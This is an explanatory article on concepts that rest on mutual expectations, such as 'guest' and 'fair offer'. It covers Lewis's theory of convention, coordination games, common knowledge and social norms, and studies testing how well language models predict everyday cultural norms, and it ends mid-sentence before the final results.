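# How AI systems can learn concepts fixed by mutual expectations, such as "noncombatant", "guest" and "fair offer"

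## What are concepts that rest on mutual expectations?

Some concepts apply to a case only because the people involved expect one another to treat it in a certain way. "Guest", "fair offer" and "noncombatant" are at least partly like this. Philosophers have written about such expectations since David Hume in the eighteenth century, usually under the name "convention", and game theorists later modelled them mathematically. AI researchers took up the subject more recently, because people now ask language models (the systems behind chatbots) to draft invitations, negotiate prices and give advice where misreading an expectation can cause offence or more serious harm.

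At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time." *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this scene to introduce taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often mean something other than what they say. A foreign passenger might thank the driver and get out, while an Iranian passenger would understand the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying. The driver's words alone don't determine whether the ride is a gift. If the driver and passenger each expect the other to understand the offer as a courtesy, the passenger owes the fare. If they are old friends who both understand the offer literally, the ride is free. If the driver means it as a courtesy but the passenger takes it literally, the driver loses the fare.

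English speakers do something similar when they say "let's do lunch sometime". The psychologists Isaacs and Clark (1990), in *Ostensible Invitations*, collected 156 sincere and insincere invitations, mostly from students' recollections. In one, Ross calls his girlfriend Cathy to cancel an evening of study because he is going out with male friends, and asks whether she wants to come. She declines. Both know that he does not expect her to accept, and each knows that the other knows. Isaacs and Clark argue that this mutual recognition separates a polite pretence from a lie. Without it, Cathy might have accepted in earnest, or she might have seen through the invitation and felt insulted because she didn't realise that Ross meant her to see through it.

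The cues for recognising the pretence vary between cultures. In the American examples, an inviter who does not mean the invitation tends not to insist. In taarof, repeating an offer after a refusal is part of the ritual, so a visitor to Iran who treats insistence as proof of sincerity will mistake ritual offers for sincere ones.

A *convention*, as used here, is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity could have served instead. A *convention-dependent concept* is one whose correct application depends at least partly on a convention among the parties. Water is not such a concept. Although the word "water" is conventional, a sample of H₂O would still be water if everybody expected everybody else to treat it as something different. Private tastes don't depend on convention either, since whether someone likes olives depends only on that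 person. The same is true of rules that one authority fixes. When a city council sets a parking fee, the fee is what the council has set, whatever drivers expect of one another.

Authority and convention overlap. Police fine people who drive on the wrong side of the road, but the philosopher David Lewis observed in *Convention* (1969), the starting point for most later work, that the fines change little. A driver who expected all the oncoming cars to keep left would keep left too, with or without police.

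### A game with two restaurants

Suppose Ada and Ben want to have dinner together but cannot reach each other beforehand. There are two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, and neither diner minds which they go to. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Apart from the diners' names, the example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). In each cell below, Ada's payoff comes first.

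| | Ben goes to Luigi's | Ben goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ada goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *coordination game*, in which each party does best by matching the other and there is more than one way to match. Each way of matching is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no party gains by changing only its own.

Let *p* be the probability, in Ada's view, that Ben goes to Luigi's. Her expected payoff is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* if she goes there herself, and 1 − *p* if she goes to Fabio's. Luigi's is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than one half. At *p* = 0.6 she should go to Luigi's, for an expected 0.6 against 0.4. At *p* = 0.4 she should go to Fabio's. Only her belief about Ben differs between the two cases; the food and her tastes are the same. The philosopher Ernie Lepore and the computer scientist Matthew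 Stone make the general point in *David Lewis on Convention* that the players' interests alone don't determine the right action, and that their expectations about one another settle it.

The threshold can be higher than one half. Lewis also considered a harsher game, which we can apply to the same diners. Suppose both get 3 for meeting at Luigi's and 1 for meeting at Fabio's, but both lose 26 if Ada goes to Luigi's while Ben goes to Fabio's. (They still get 0 for the opposite mismatch.) Ada should now choose Luigi's only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be above 0.9. If she is 80 percent sure that Ben will go to Luigi's, she does better at Fabio's, even though both would prefer to meet at Luigi's. How much doubt a practice can survive, from a good deal to almost none, therefore depends on how much people lose when their trust is misplaced.

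So far Ada needs only a *first-order expectation*, an expectation about what Ben will do. But Ben is choosing by the same reasoning, so what he does depends on what he expects her to do. To predict him, she may need a *second-order expectation*, which is what she thinks he expects her to do. Suppose she is sure Ben will be at Luigi's because they ate there last week, and then learns that he believes she is going to Fabio's. She should revise her first-order expectation, even though Ben's tastes haven't changed.

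Lewis defined the higher orders by repetition, so a third-order expectation is an expectation about someone else's second-order expectation, and so on. He thought that we rarely have expectations above about the fourth order, and that ordinary situations usually justify the simple ones directly. Last week's dinner justifies Ada's and Ben's because it makes Luigi's stand out to both of them, and each can see that it stands out to the other.

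### When a regularity is a convention

Ada and Ben now eat together every Thursday, always at Luigi's, and no longer discuss where to go. Lewis's 1969 definition of a convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, concerns a regularity R (going to Luigi's) in the behaviour of a population P (Ada and Ben) in a recurrent situation S (Thursday dinner). R is a convention if and only if five conditions hold in every instance of S, and it is common knowledge in P that they hold.

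1. *Everyone conforms to R.* Both go to Luigi's.
2. *Everyone expects everyone else to conform to R.* Ada expects Ben there and he expects her. These are first-order expectations.
3. *Everyone has approximately the same preferences regarding all possible combinations of actions.* Both rank a shared dinner above a missed one, and neither profits from the other's wasted trip.
4. *As long as no more than one person departs from R, everyone wants that last person to follow it too.* If Ben is going to Luigi's, he and Ada both want her to go too. Lewis used the point to exclude a certain kind of dress code. People who dress like the majority but enjoy having a few badly dressed guests to sneer at do not want everyone to conform, so their regularity is not a convention in his sense.
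5. *There is an alternative, R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, and everyone would prefer that everyone conform to R′ if at least all but one did.* Here R′ is going to Fabio's. Eating and sleeping are regularities too, but they fail this condition, because people have no workable alternative to them.

*Common knowledge* is stronger than shared knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Condition 2 is itself common knowledge, so Ada knows that Ben expects her at Luigi's. The definition therefore includes second-order expectations.

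Nobody can hold an endless series of thoughts, and even a short piece of the series is unwieldy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 propositions in the first four levels for two people, and 340 for four people. It also sets out a finite alternative that goes back to Lewis, in which common knowledge rests on a shared basis. Suppose Ada and Ben had agreed on the restaurant by phone. Each knows that the call took place, the call shows each that the other knows this too, and it shows each that they both expect to meet at Luigi's. From these three facts, either could work out as many levels as they needed. A text message from Ada would not provide such a basis if she couldn't tell whether Ben had read it, even if he had.

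The definition does not require anyone to have agreed to anything. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to follow a rule that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited, and newcomers heard about the rule or learned it from experience. The rule could equally have been that the person called would ring back, or the older of the two. This case is closer to the taxi case than the restaurant case is, since the two people have different roles and must know who has which.

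Lewis later loosened the definition. The version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* summarises requires the conditions to hold only nearly always. It also replaces the requirement of similar preferences with the condition that believing that others conform gives each person a reason to conform. Critics have attacked almost every clause of the original definition, but *Convention for One*, a recent philosophical note that proposes extending the account to individuals, still describes it as arguably the received view.

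### Guest, fair offer, noncombatant

How well the restaurant game fits a concept depends on how much the parties want the same thing. Lewis took the idea of a spectrum of games from the economist Thomas Schelling. The spectrum runs from games in which the players' payoffs are equal in every outcome to games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Lewis limited his theory to cases where the players' interests mostly coincide.

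The concept "guest" is near that end. A guest has a *status*, a standing that carries rights and duties because others recognise it. For example, a guest can eat the host's food without paying, but may have to refuse it once or twice first. Host and guest both want the visit to pass without embarrassment. Their interests are not identical (the taxi driver does want the fare), but each does better if they both read the offer the same way.

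The two parties to a "fair offer" have partly opposed interests. Suppose a seller would accept anything over 100 euros for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 200. A sale at any price in between creates a *surplus*, a total gain for the two to share, of 100 euros. Both lose it if they fail to agree, but each extra euro on the price moves a euro from the buyer to the seller. Game theorists model this kind of conflict by changing the restaurant payoffs so that Ada gets 2 and Ben 1 at Luigi's, and the reverse at Fabio's. Each equilibrium now favours one of them. They could get equal expected payoffs by choosing at random, with Ada going to Luigi's two times in three and Ben one time in three. That is also an equilibrium, but they miss each other so often that each can expect only 2/3, less than the worse-off diner gets when they always meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,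 each can expect 3/2 if both instead follow a single coin toss. The coin helps only as long as each expects the other to abide by it, and a customary idea of a fair split may work in much the same way.

"Noncombatant" marks out people whom enemies in a war are not supposed to attack. Each side might prefer a war in which both spare farmers and medics to one in which neither does, but still be tempted to gain an edge by breaking the rule. This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When the game is played only once, it has no equilibrium of the kind Lewis required. The economist Robert Sugden has argued that when the game repeats, a practice of cooperating for as long as the other side cooperates can become a convention. States have also written down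 rules of war, and Lepore and Stone cite the Geneva Conventions as an example of conventions that begin with an explicit agreement the parties continue to regard as binding.

People disagree about how far any of the three concepts is conventional. Someone may hold that killing an unarmed farmer is wrong whatever the two armies expect of each other, and that convention decides at most the doubtful cases. In *Conventions and Moral Norms*, Bruno Verbeek (2008) defends Lewis's approach for some moral norms but acknowledges that conventionalism about morality has drawn sustained criticism. Other philosophers treat conventionality as a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor measures how arbitrary a practice is by how likely it was to emerge, and concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional. On that view, the useful question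 about "guest" or "noncombatant" is which parts of its use could easily have been different.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, a program runs the network through an enormous body of text, piece by piece. At each point the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. The next stage, *fine-tuning*, trains the existing model further on selected examples or preferences. Each example pairs a request with a good answer. The preferences come from human raters, who compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers can then train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use its scores as a reward, or they can use Direct Preference Optimization, which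 adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, a small open model, in two ways, with examples and with Direct Preference Optimization. They used 532 training items about taarof, including pairs of culturally appropriate and inappropriate replies to the same situation. They also tried putting twelve worked examples in the prompt, which takes less compute and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

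## What must a learner get right: behaviour, expectations or recognised status?

The taarof training items show a model which reply suits a situation, but not why. The model might learn that passengers usually refuse a free ride. It might learn that drivers expect a refusal and that passengers know this. Or it might learn that the words "be my guest" do not by themselves give the passenger the status of a guest, so the passenger still owes the fare. Any of these would lead to the right answer on an ordinary taxi ride, but they lead to different answers when a practice is changing or when people misjudge one another. Philosophers disagree about which of them a concept like "guest" depends on.

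### Copying what others have done

On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and it requires no expectations. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) adopts this account and gives the example of saying "hello" on picking up the phone. Another word would do as well, and if other people switched to one, each speaker would have a reason to switch too. Skilled woodworking also passes from person to person, but mainly because it produces things that hold together, so it is not a convention. The parties to a convention need not all do the same thing. Manufacturers keep a thread size in use by cutting bolts to fit existing nuts, and hosts and guests fit their behaviour together in a similar way.

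Leibo and colleagues express "because of precedent" as a condition on probabilities. Let *a* be saying "hello", *m* a person's memories, and *m′* the same memories with every "hello" replaced by another greeting, *a′* (their example is "duck duck duck"). The person is sensitive to convention if P(*a* | *m′*) < P(*a* | *m*) and P(*a* | *m′*) < P(*a′* | *m′*). That is, the edit makes "hello" less likely than it was before and less likely than the new greeting. The fraction of memories that must be edited before the new greeting becomes more likely than "hello" measures how strongly precedent influences the person.

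To recognise a convention in this sense, a learner needs more than many recordings of it. A million phone calls that open with "hello" don't show whether people copy the word or whether it has some advantage over other greetings. It helps to compare populations and to observe changes of practice. Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, recalls that Swedish drivers switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight, on 1 September 1967. Driving on the left evidently had little advantage apart from precedent.

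Binmore also thinks that conventions can work without anyone understanding them. Young birds of some species learn songs from experienced birds and use them to decide who mates with whom, and he suspects that people understand most of their own conventions about as little as the birds do. A language model trained to continue text also reproduces precedent, so if he is right, it already has much of what it needs to follow conventions.

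### Expectations and disapproval

Copying does not explain why people do things they would rather not do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri addresses such cases in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She defines a *social norm* as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold two kinds of expectation. They expect enough other people to follow the rule (an empirical expectation), and they believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). Empirical expectations are first-order, while normative expectations are second-order because they concern what others expect of oneself.

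It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a person's choice depends on what others do and think. One diner may tip because she thinks waiters deserve it, and would go on tipping if everyone else stopped. Another may leave the same tip only because the people around him do and would think badly of him otherwise. To tell them apart, a learner has to find out what each would do if other people's behaviour or opinions changed. It can ask them, or watch what they do when other people's behaviour changes but their opinions don't, or the reverse.

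Leibo and colleagues define normative behaviour in terms of *sanctions*, which are words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it and that pattern has a wide *scope*, meaning that it applies among strangers across a society. Disapproval of littering in parks has wide scope, whereas the expectation in one author's childhood family that everyone wash their hands on coming home has narrow scope. A sanction need not reach the person it concerns. For example, someone who hears gossip about a neighbour's rudeness learns what counts as rude.

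Sanctions can reveal what a norm is about. Leibo and colleagues describe a study of the Turkana, nomadic herders in northwest Kenya whose norms support taking part in cattle raids. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd told participants stories about a warrior who had contributed nothing to a raid and asked which penalties they would endorse, such as criticism or refusing to lend him an animal. Participants endorsed penalties significantly more often when the warrior was a coward than when he was unskilled. A learner given only the fact that neither man had helped would have missed the norm.

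But the learner has to recognise sanctions. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, living with Inuit people in northern Canada, misread repeated warnings against public displays of emotion, and her hosts had to give stronger and stronger ones. There may also be no disapproval to observe when everybody obeys a norm, even though people obey because they expect disapproval if they don't. Bicchieri's account handles this difficulty better.

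### Recognised status

The philosopher John Searle argues in *Human Social Reality and Language* that a status depends on a group accepting that someone or something has it. His formula is "X counts as Y in context C". A person whom the householder has invited in (X) counts as a guest (Y) in that home (C). Unlike a knife, which cuts because of its shape, a banknote works as money only because people accept it as money. Searle calls the banknote's role as money a status function, and he holds that every status function carries rights, duties or similar powers. Statuses can also build on one another. Certain sounds count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as a promise, and a promise of the right sort counts as a contract.

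A learner would then need to know what qualifies someone for the status, what the status entitles or obliges them to do, where it applies, and whether the group accepts it. Explicit rules and declarations supply some of this information, but people can also confer a status without any rule. In Searle's example, members of a group keep saying that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives. They are treating Sally as the boss, and the only evidence of her status is how they treat her.

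In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala (2014) argue that recognition of this kind consists of rules that are also equilibria. Suppose two farmers could each use the same plot of land. If both use it, they fight and each gets 0. If both keep off, each gets 1. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. They can avoid fights by following the rule that whoever arrived first uses the land. Neither gains by breaking the rule while the other follows it, so the rule is an equilibrium. If each is equally likely to arrive first, each averages 1.5. Male speckled wood butterflies settle contests over patches of sunlight in much the same way, and the earlier arrival nearly always keeps the patch. Hindriks and Guala don't count this as an institution, because the butterflies can follow only that one rule. People can represent a rule in words or symbols, so they can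 invent others.

Hindriks and Guala start from the rule that the first to occupy a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use. They use the word "property" to split this rule in two. If someone is first to occupy the land, it is her property, and if it is her property, she has the right to its exclusive use. The new word saves effort, but people who follow the two halves behave exactly as they did under the original rule. "Guest" might work the same way, linking the facts that make someone a guest to what guests may do. A model could easily learn one half without the other, for example by recognising invitations but not knowing that a guest should refuse the first offer of food.

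On this view, a learner needs more evidence than the text of a rule. Hindriks and Guala cite North American highways where the limit is 65 miles an hour but many people drive at 65 to 75. Drivers expect the police to tolerate this, and the police have reason to do so, which makes the effective limit about 75. Someone who had read only the traffic code would wrongly predict how fast people drive and when they are fined.

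Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, rejects the reduction. Each farmer's strategy specifies whether to use the land, whereas an owner has a right to use it but doesn't have to. Searle argues that Hindriks and Guala introduced the word "right" in their summary without deriving it from the strategies. He also points out that, apart from the law, his only reason to drive on the right is that everyone else does, whereas his obligation to keep a promise does not depend on whether others keep theirs. He suspects that most people break most of their promises. Amadae (2011), in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention*, criticises Lewis on related grounds, arguing that he reduces obligation to the satisfaction of individual preferences.

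Searle seems correct that a right differs from a habit of giving way. The difference often doesn't matter for predicting what people will do, since Hindriks and Guala's two descriptions cover the same behaviour, but it does matter for a model that gives advice. If most customers of a small firm pay late, a model that learned only this pattern might tell the next customer that nothing is due until later. It would have missed the customer's debt and the firm's right to complain.

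### Do conventions need common knowledge?

Lewis required a convention to be common knowledge, but Binmore argues that this would rule out most of the conventions people live by. In the standard theory of knowledge, something becomes common knowledge only through a public event, which cannot happen without everybody knowing that it has happened. Eye contact between two people is such an event, but a whole nation hardly ever has one because its members cannot observe one another observing. Nations still have conventions, such as languages, currencies and which side of the road to drive on. Binmore concludes that the definition of a convention should not require common knowledge.

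The philosopher Giacomo Sillari, among others, answers that Lewis was not writing about knowledge. Campigotto (2020), in *Frames, reasoning, and the emergence of conventions*, notes that Lewis came to regret the term "common knowledge", because what he had described need not be knowledge or even true. A better name is *common reason to believe*. An event like Ada and Ben's phone call gives people such reasons, even if nobody works through the higher levels or holds the beliefs.

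This answers part of Binmore's objection, but it still assumes that everyone draws the same conclusion from the same evidence, which Campigotto considers too strict. American drivers, for example, have each met a different sample of other drivers and cannot inspect one another's experience. Campigotto's proposal lets people see a situation differently, and even be wrong about one another, as long as nothing that happens proves them wrong.

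Binmore had to deal with a well-known opposing argument, the puzzle in Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Suppose Ada and Ben meet at Luigi's unless it is closed, which happens with probability 0.49, and only Ada hears of a closure. Each gets 2 if they meet at Luigi's when it is open, or at Fabio's when Luigi's is closed. Someone who goes to Fabio's alone loses 4. Someone who goes to Luigi's when it is closed, or when the other has gone to Fabio's, gets 0. The payoffs and the 0.49 come from *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari 2022). If Luigi's is open, Ada goes there and sends nothing. If it is closed, her computer emails Ben's, his automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost.

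1. *Ben has received nothing.* Either Luigi's is open (probability 0.51), or it is closed and the first email got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). He can be about 99 percent sure that it is open and that Ada is there. Luigi's is worth at least 1.98 to him and Fabio's at most −3.94, so he goes to Luigi's.
2. *Ada has sent one email and received no confirmation.* Either her email got lost (0.01), or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). It is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, that Ben received nothing and is going to Luigi's. Fabio's is therefore worth at most 2 × 0.4975 − 4 × 0.5025, or about −1.02. Luigi's is worth 0, so she goes there although she knows it is closed.
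3. *Ben has received one email but no answer to his confirmation.* By the same arithmetic, his confirmation probably got lost. That leaves Ada where she was in step 2, on her way to Luigi's, so he goes there too.

The same step works for any number of messages. Even after fifty confirmations, Ada and Ben both go to a restaurant they know is closed. Rubinstein argued that a long but finite chain of "I know that you know" can differ greatly from common knowledge. Many readers took the game to show that people cannot coordinate without common knowledge.

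Binmore attributes the failure to coordinate to the automatic replies. He and the economist Larry Samuelson studied a version in which the players choose whether to confirm, and it has many equilibria in which they coordinate. In the simplest, Ada proposes Fabio's, Ben answers "OK", and both go. Ben cannot be sure that his answer arrived, but if the risk of its being lost is 1 percent, going to Fabio's has an expected value of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 for him. Because no further message is due, silence gives him no reason to think his answer was lost. In the original game, silence after the first email has been sent always means that a message was lost. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, also rejects the conclusion that such people could not coordinate, but attributes it to the assumption that their rationality is common knowledge.

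Binmore's version is closer to how people make arrangements. Under it, a model that makes arrangements on someone's behalf needs to learn which reply people treat as settling the matter, and would gain little from extra levels of "she knows that he knows". Other equilibria have more confirmations, and Binmore compares them to dinner parties where guests take an age to reach the door because everyone keeps assuring everyone else that it is all right to leave.

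### Ten diners who dislike tipping

Suppose ten people eat together and each decides whether to leave a €5 tip. All ten privately dislike tipping, and none would think less of someone who left nothing. But each expects the other nine to tip and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. If each would pay €1 to avoid one fellow diner's disapproval, each would pay €9 to avoid the disapproval they expect from all nine, so everybody tips. This fits Bicchieri's account of a social norm, but it isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because nobody wants the others to tip.

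Now the diners tell one another, at the table, that they dislike tipping and wouldn't mind if someone left nothing. The expected cost of leaving nothing falls from €9 to zero. Three learners, each with a different kind of information, would have made these predictions:

| What the learner knows | Before the conversation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Private preferences about tipping | Nobody tips | Nobody tips |
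| Past behaviour | Everybody tips | Everybody tips |
| Expectations, and what would change them | Everybody tips | Nobody tips |

Only the learner that tracks expectations is right both times. The one that tracks private preferences is right afterwards, but it would have made the same prediction the day before and been wrong.

Whether tipping ends also depends on how many diners speak up and what they say. If only three do, each of the ten can still expect at least six others to disapprove of not tipping. That disapproval is worse for them than paying the tip, so they all go on tipping. Tipping may also survive if all ten speak up but say only that they dislike paying. People can dislike paying tax and still disapprove of those who evade it, and each diner may suppose that the others feel the same way about tips.

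It also matters whether the news is public. If each diner gets a private note saying that none of the others minds, she may still worry that the others haven't seen such a note and will frown at her for the sake of appearances. A statement to the whole table removes that worry. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), students all know that their instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows until one of them says so aloud. Common knowledge can therefore matter at a table of ten, even if Binmore is right about nations.

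The pattern in this invented example also occurs in real groups. Citing Bicchieri and Yoshitaka Fukui, Campigotto describes juvenile gangs whose members often admit in private to deep unease about what the gang does. They hide this unease from one another, and each mistakes the others' conformity for approval, a mistake that nothing they see in the gang corrects.

### Preferences and shared norms in training

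The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that AI developers have been aligning models to the wrong thing. They train models on people's preferences between answers or on written principles. Hadfield argues that human groups instead depend on shared, changing judgments about what is acceptable, which they reach through everything from campfire talk to courts. In her view, a well-aligned model would be able to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members accept, above all by noticing what they punish. Some of what it found might be arbitrary, so Hadfield's group tests whether AI agents that join a community can detect "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

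The example of the ten diners supports part of this argument. If a developer asked each of them whether they liked tipping and trained a model on the answers, the model's advice to a newcomer would be to leave no tip. That would be a poor guide to what the diners do, and averaging their answers would not help, because all ten are the same.

But developers usually ask raters to compare answers, not to report their tastes. If the diners had to choose between "leave a tip" and "leave nothing" as advice to a visitor, they might well all choose the tip, because they expect the others to disapprove of anyone who leaves nothing. Their choices would then reflect some of their expectations about other people. After the talk, someone made a similar point to Hadfield, asking whether each person has a model of the shared norms that training on preferences could extract. Hadfield agreed that people have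 one, but replied that the norms keep changing, as mask-wearing did during the Covid pandemic, so a model must keep learning them.

That reply seems right, but the example of the diners suggests a further problem. A rater who chooses "leave a tip" may like tipping, may think it right, or may only fear the others' disapproval. The recorded choice is the same in each case, so it gives the model no evidence that a frank conversation could end the practice. Hadfield's argument is therefore strong against training on private tastes but weaker against training on preferences between answers, where the problem is that the data mix people's own views with their expectations and soon go out of date.

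Expectations can be measured separately from behaviour. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a way to do this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They earn money if their rating matches the most common rating among the other participants. This gives them a reason to choose the rating they expect from others, even if they disagree with it, which makes the task a coordination game. Krupka and Weber expect the shared norm to serve as the game's *focal point*, an option that people choose without communicating because they expect it to stand out to one another. They tested the method on versions of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The ratings,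 together with the money at stake, predicted how people's choices changed between versions.

The ten diners would probably rate leaving nothing as inappropriate if the experimenter paid them for matching the most common answer, and as all right if the experimenter asked for their own opinion in confidence. The gap between the two ratings would show that they misjudge one another. Developers could put both questions to the people who rate a model's answers. But paying for matches rewards participants for guessing the most common answer, whatever makes it common, so a group that chose the middle of the scale because it seemed a safe guess would appear to share a norm.

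## How much of a society's conventions can a model learn from text?

Before fine-tuning, a language model learns mostly from text. It can still learn a lot about conventions this way, because people often write about them. Iranians explain taarof to foreigners, newcomers to the United States ask online how much to tip, and advice columnists rule on whether a guest may bring a friend. Arguments are especially informative. If someone complains that a colleague eats fish at his desk and half the replies tell her to mind her own business, the thread contains a behaviour, a situation, disapproval and a dispute about how widely people share it. A model trained to continue such threads has to predict the disapproval.

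People mostly write about conventions that someone has broken, disputed or failed to understand. Hardly anyone writes that they talked to a friend on the bus and nobody minded. Some societies also produce far more text than others. A model trained on a lot of text about American buses and little about Zambian ones may apply American conventions to both. If these concerns are right, models should be most accurate about the conventions people discuss, and should describe societies as more alike than they are.

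In early tests, models gave simple verdicts. For *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to turn etiquette rules for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, into about 2,600 short stories. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show that he enjoyed the meal. The model must judge this acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. In the Egyptian setting it is unacceptable, because a guest should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. Even when the prompt included the rule, the best models of the time judged fewer than 82 percent of the stories correctly, while people judged more than 95 percent correctly. When the prompt gave only the country and a general value, such as respect for the host's effort, the models got fewer than 60 percent right.

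A verdict does not measure how strongly people feel, so it cannot show whether Egyptians mind a clean plate a little more than Mexicans do or much more. NormAd also took every rule from a written guide for outsiders, so it tested only conventions that someone had already thought worth writing down.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

Rating scales allow finer comparisons and can cover behaviour too ordinary for an etiquette guide. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) asked 555 Americans about 37 behaviours, from drinking water to fighting, in 15 situations, such as in church or on a date. Each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

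In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each combination. It was off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than at least 96 percent of the participants.

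This comparison favours the models, because they were predicting an average while the participants were giving their own ratings. Someone who doesn't mind shouting in bars counted as inaccurate even if she knew that others do. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. The six models they tested were still clearly more accurate than the average person. Pooling the models' estimates hardly improved accuracy, because different models made similar errors. People's errors differed more, so pooling their estimates helped a great deal. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best.

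Some of the models' shared errors suggest what text leaves out. Americans rated reading in church about 6.4 out of 9, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the participants thought of hymns and prayers, while the model treated reading as a solitary activity that might disturb the service. All four models rated mumbling at the movies below 2, while the participants rated it 4.0. Mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, though it sounds rude in general. The models also overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the movies, perhaps because fiction often includes such kisses but seldom mentions the people sitting behind the couple. Household routines may be even harder to learn. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, a 2026 test of norms for tasks such as cleaning and tidying, even the strongest models struggled when a norm was left implicit.

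A model can also do well on the American ratings without knowing much about American conventions. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova found that four properties of a behaviour (how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable it is) explained 62 percent of the variation in how appropriate people found the 37 behaviours overall. Shouting, for example, bothers bystanders in most places. Researchers have to compare societies to find out whether a model knows the parts of a practice that could easily have been different.

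### Ninety societies

The largest comparison of this kind is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) describe in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations (150 scenarios) on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

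In September 2026, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling used this survey to test language models, in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Their prompt named a society and a scenario and asked for the average rating that people there would give. They ran it five times on GPT-5 for each of the 13,468 combinations that had survey ratings, and later did the same with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

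A model can go wrong about cultural differences in two separate ways. It can misjudge how large they are, or it can misjudge which societies are strict and which are permissive. Suppose three societies rate eating on a bus, and three imaginary models estimate the averages:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Spread relative to survey | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Survey** | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
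| **Model X** | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| **Model Y** | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Model Z** | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Spread here means the standard deviation, which measures how far the values typically lie from their average. The average is zero in every row, so we can square the values directly. For the survey, the three squares add up to 2. Dividing by 2 (one less than the number of societies) and taking the square root gives a spread of 1. For Model Z, the squares add up to 0.42, which gives a spread of 0.46. Eriksson and colleagues call the ratio of the model's spread to the survey's *compression*, and a ratio below 1 means that the model makes the societies too similar.

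The correlation measures how closely the pattern of differences in the estimates matches the pattern in the survey. For Model Z, multiplying each estimate by the survey value above it and adding the results gives (−1 × 0.1) + (0 × −0.5) + (1 × 0.4) = 0.3. The largest total that estimates with this spread could have produced is √(2 × 0.42), or about 0.92, and dividing 0.3 by that total gives a correlation of 0.33. A perfect match would give 1, and estimates unrelated to the survey would give about 0.

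Model X puts the societies in the right order but understates the differences. Model Y gets the size of the differences right but wrongly ranks B, rather than A, as the strictest society. Model Z makes both mistakes. Someone moving from A to B who relied on Model Z would wrongly expect people in B to be less tolerant of eating on the bus than people in A.

The real models did about as badly as Model Z:

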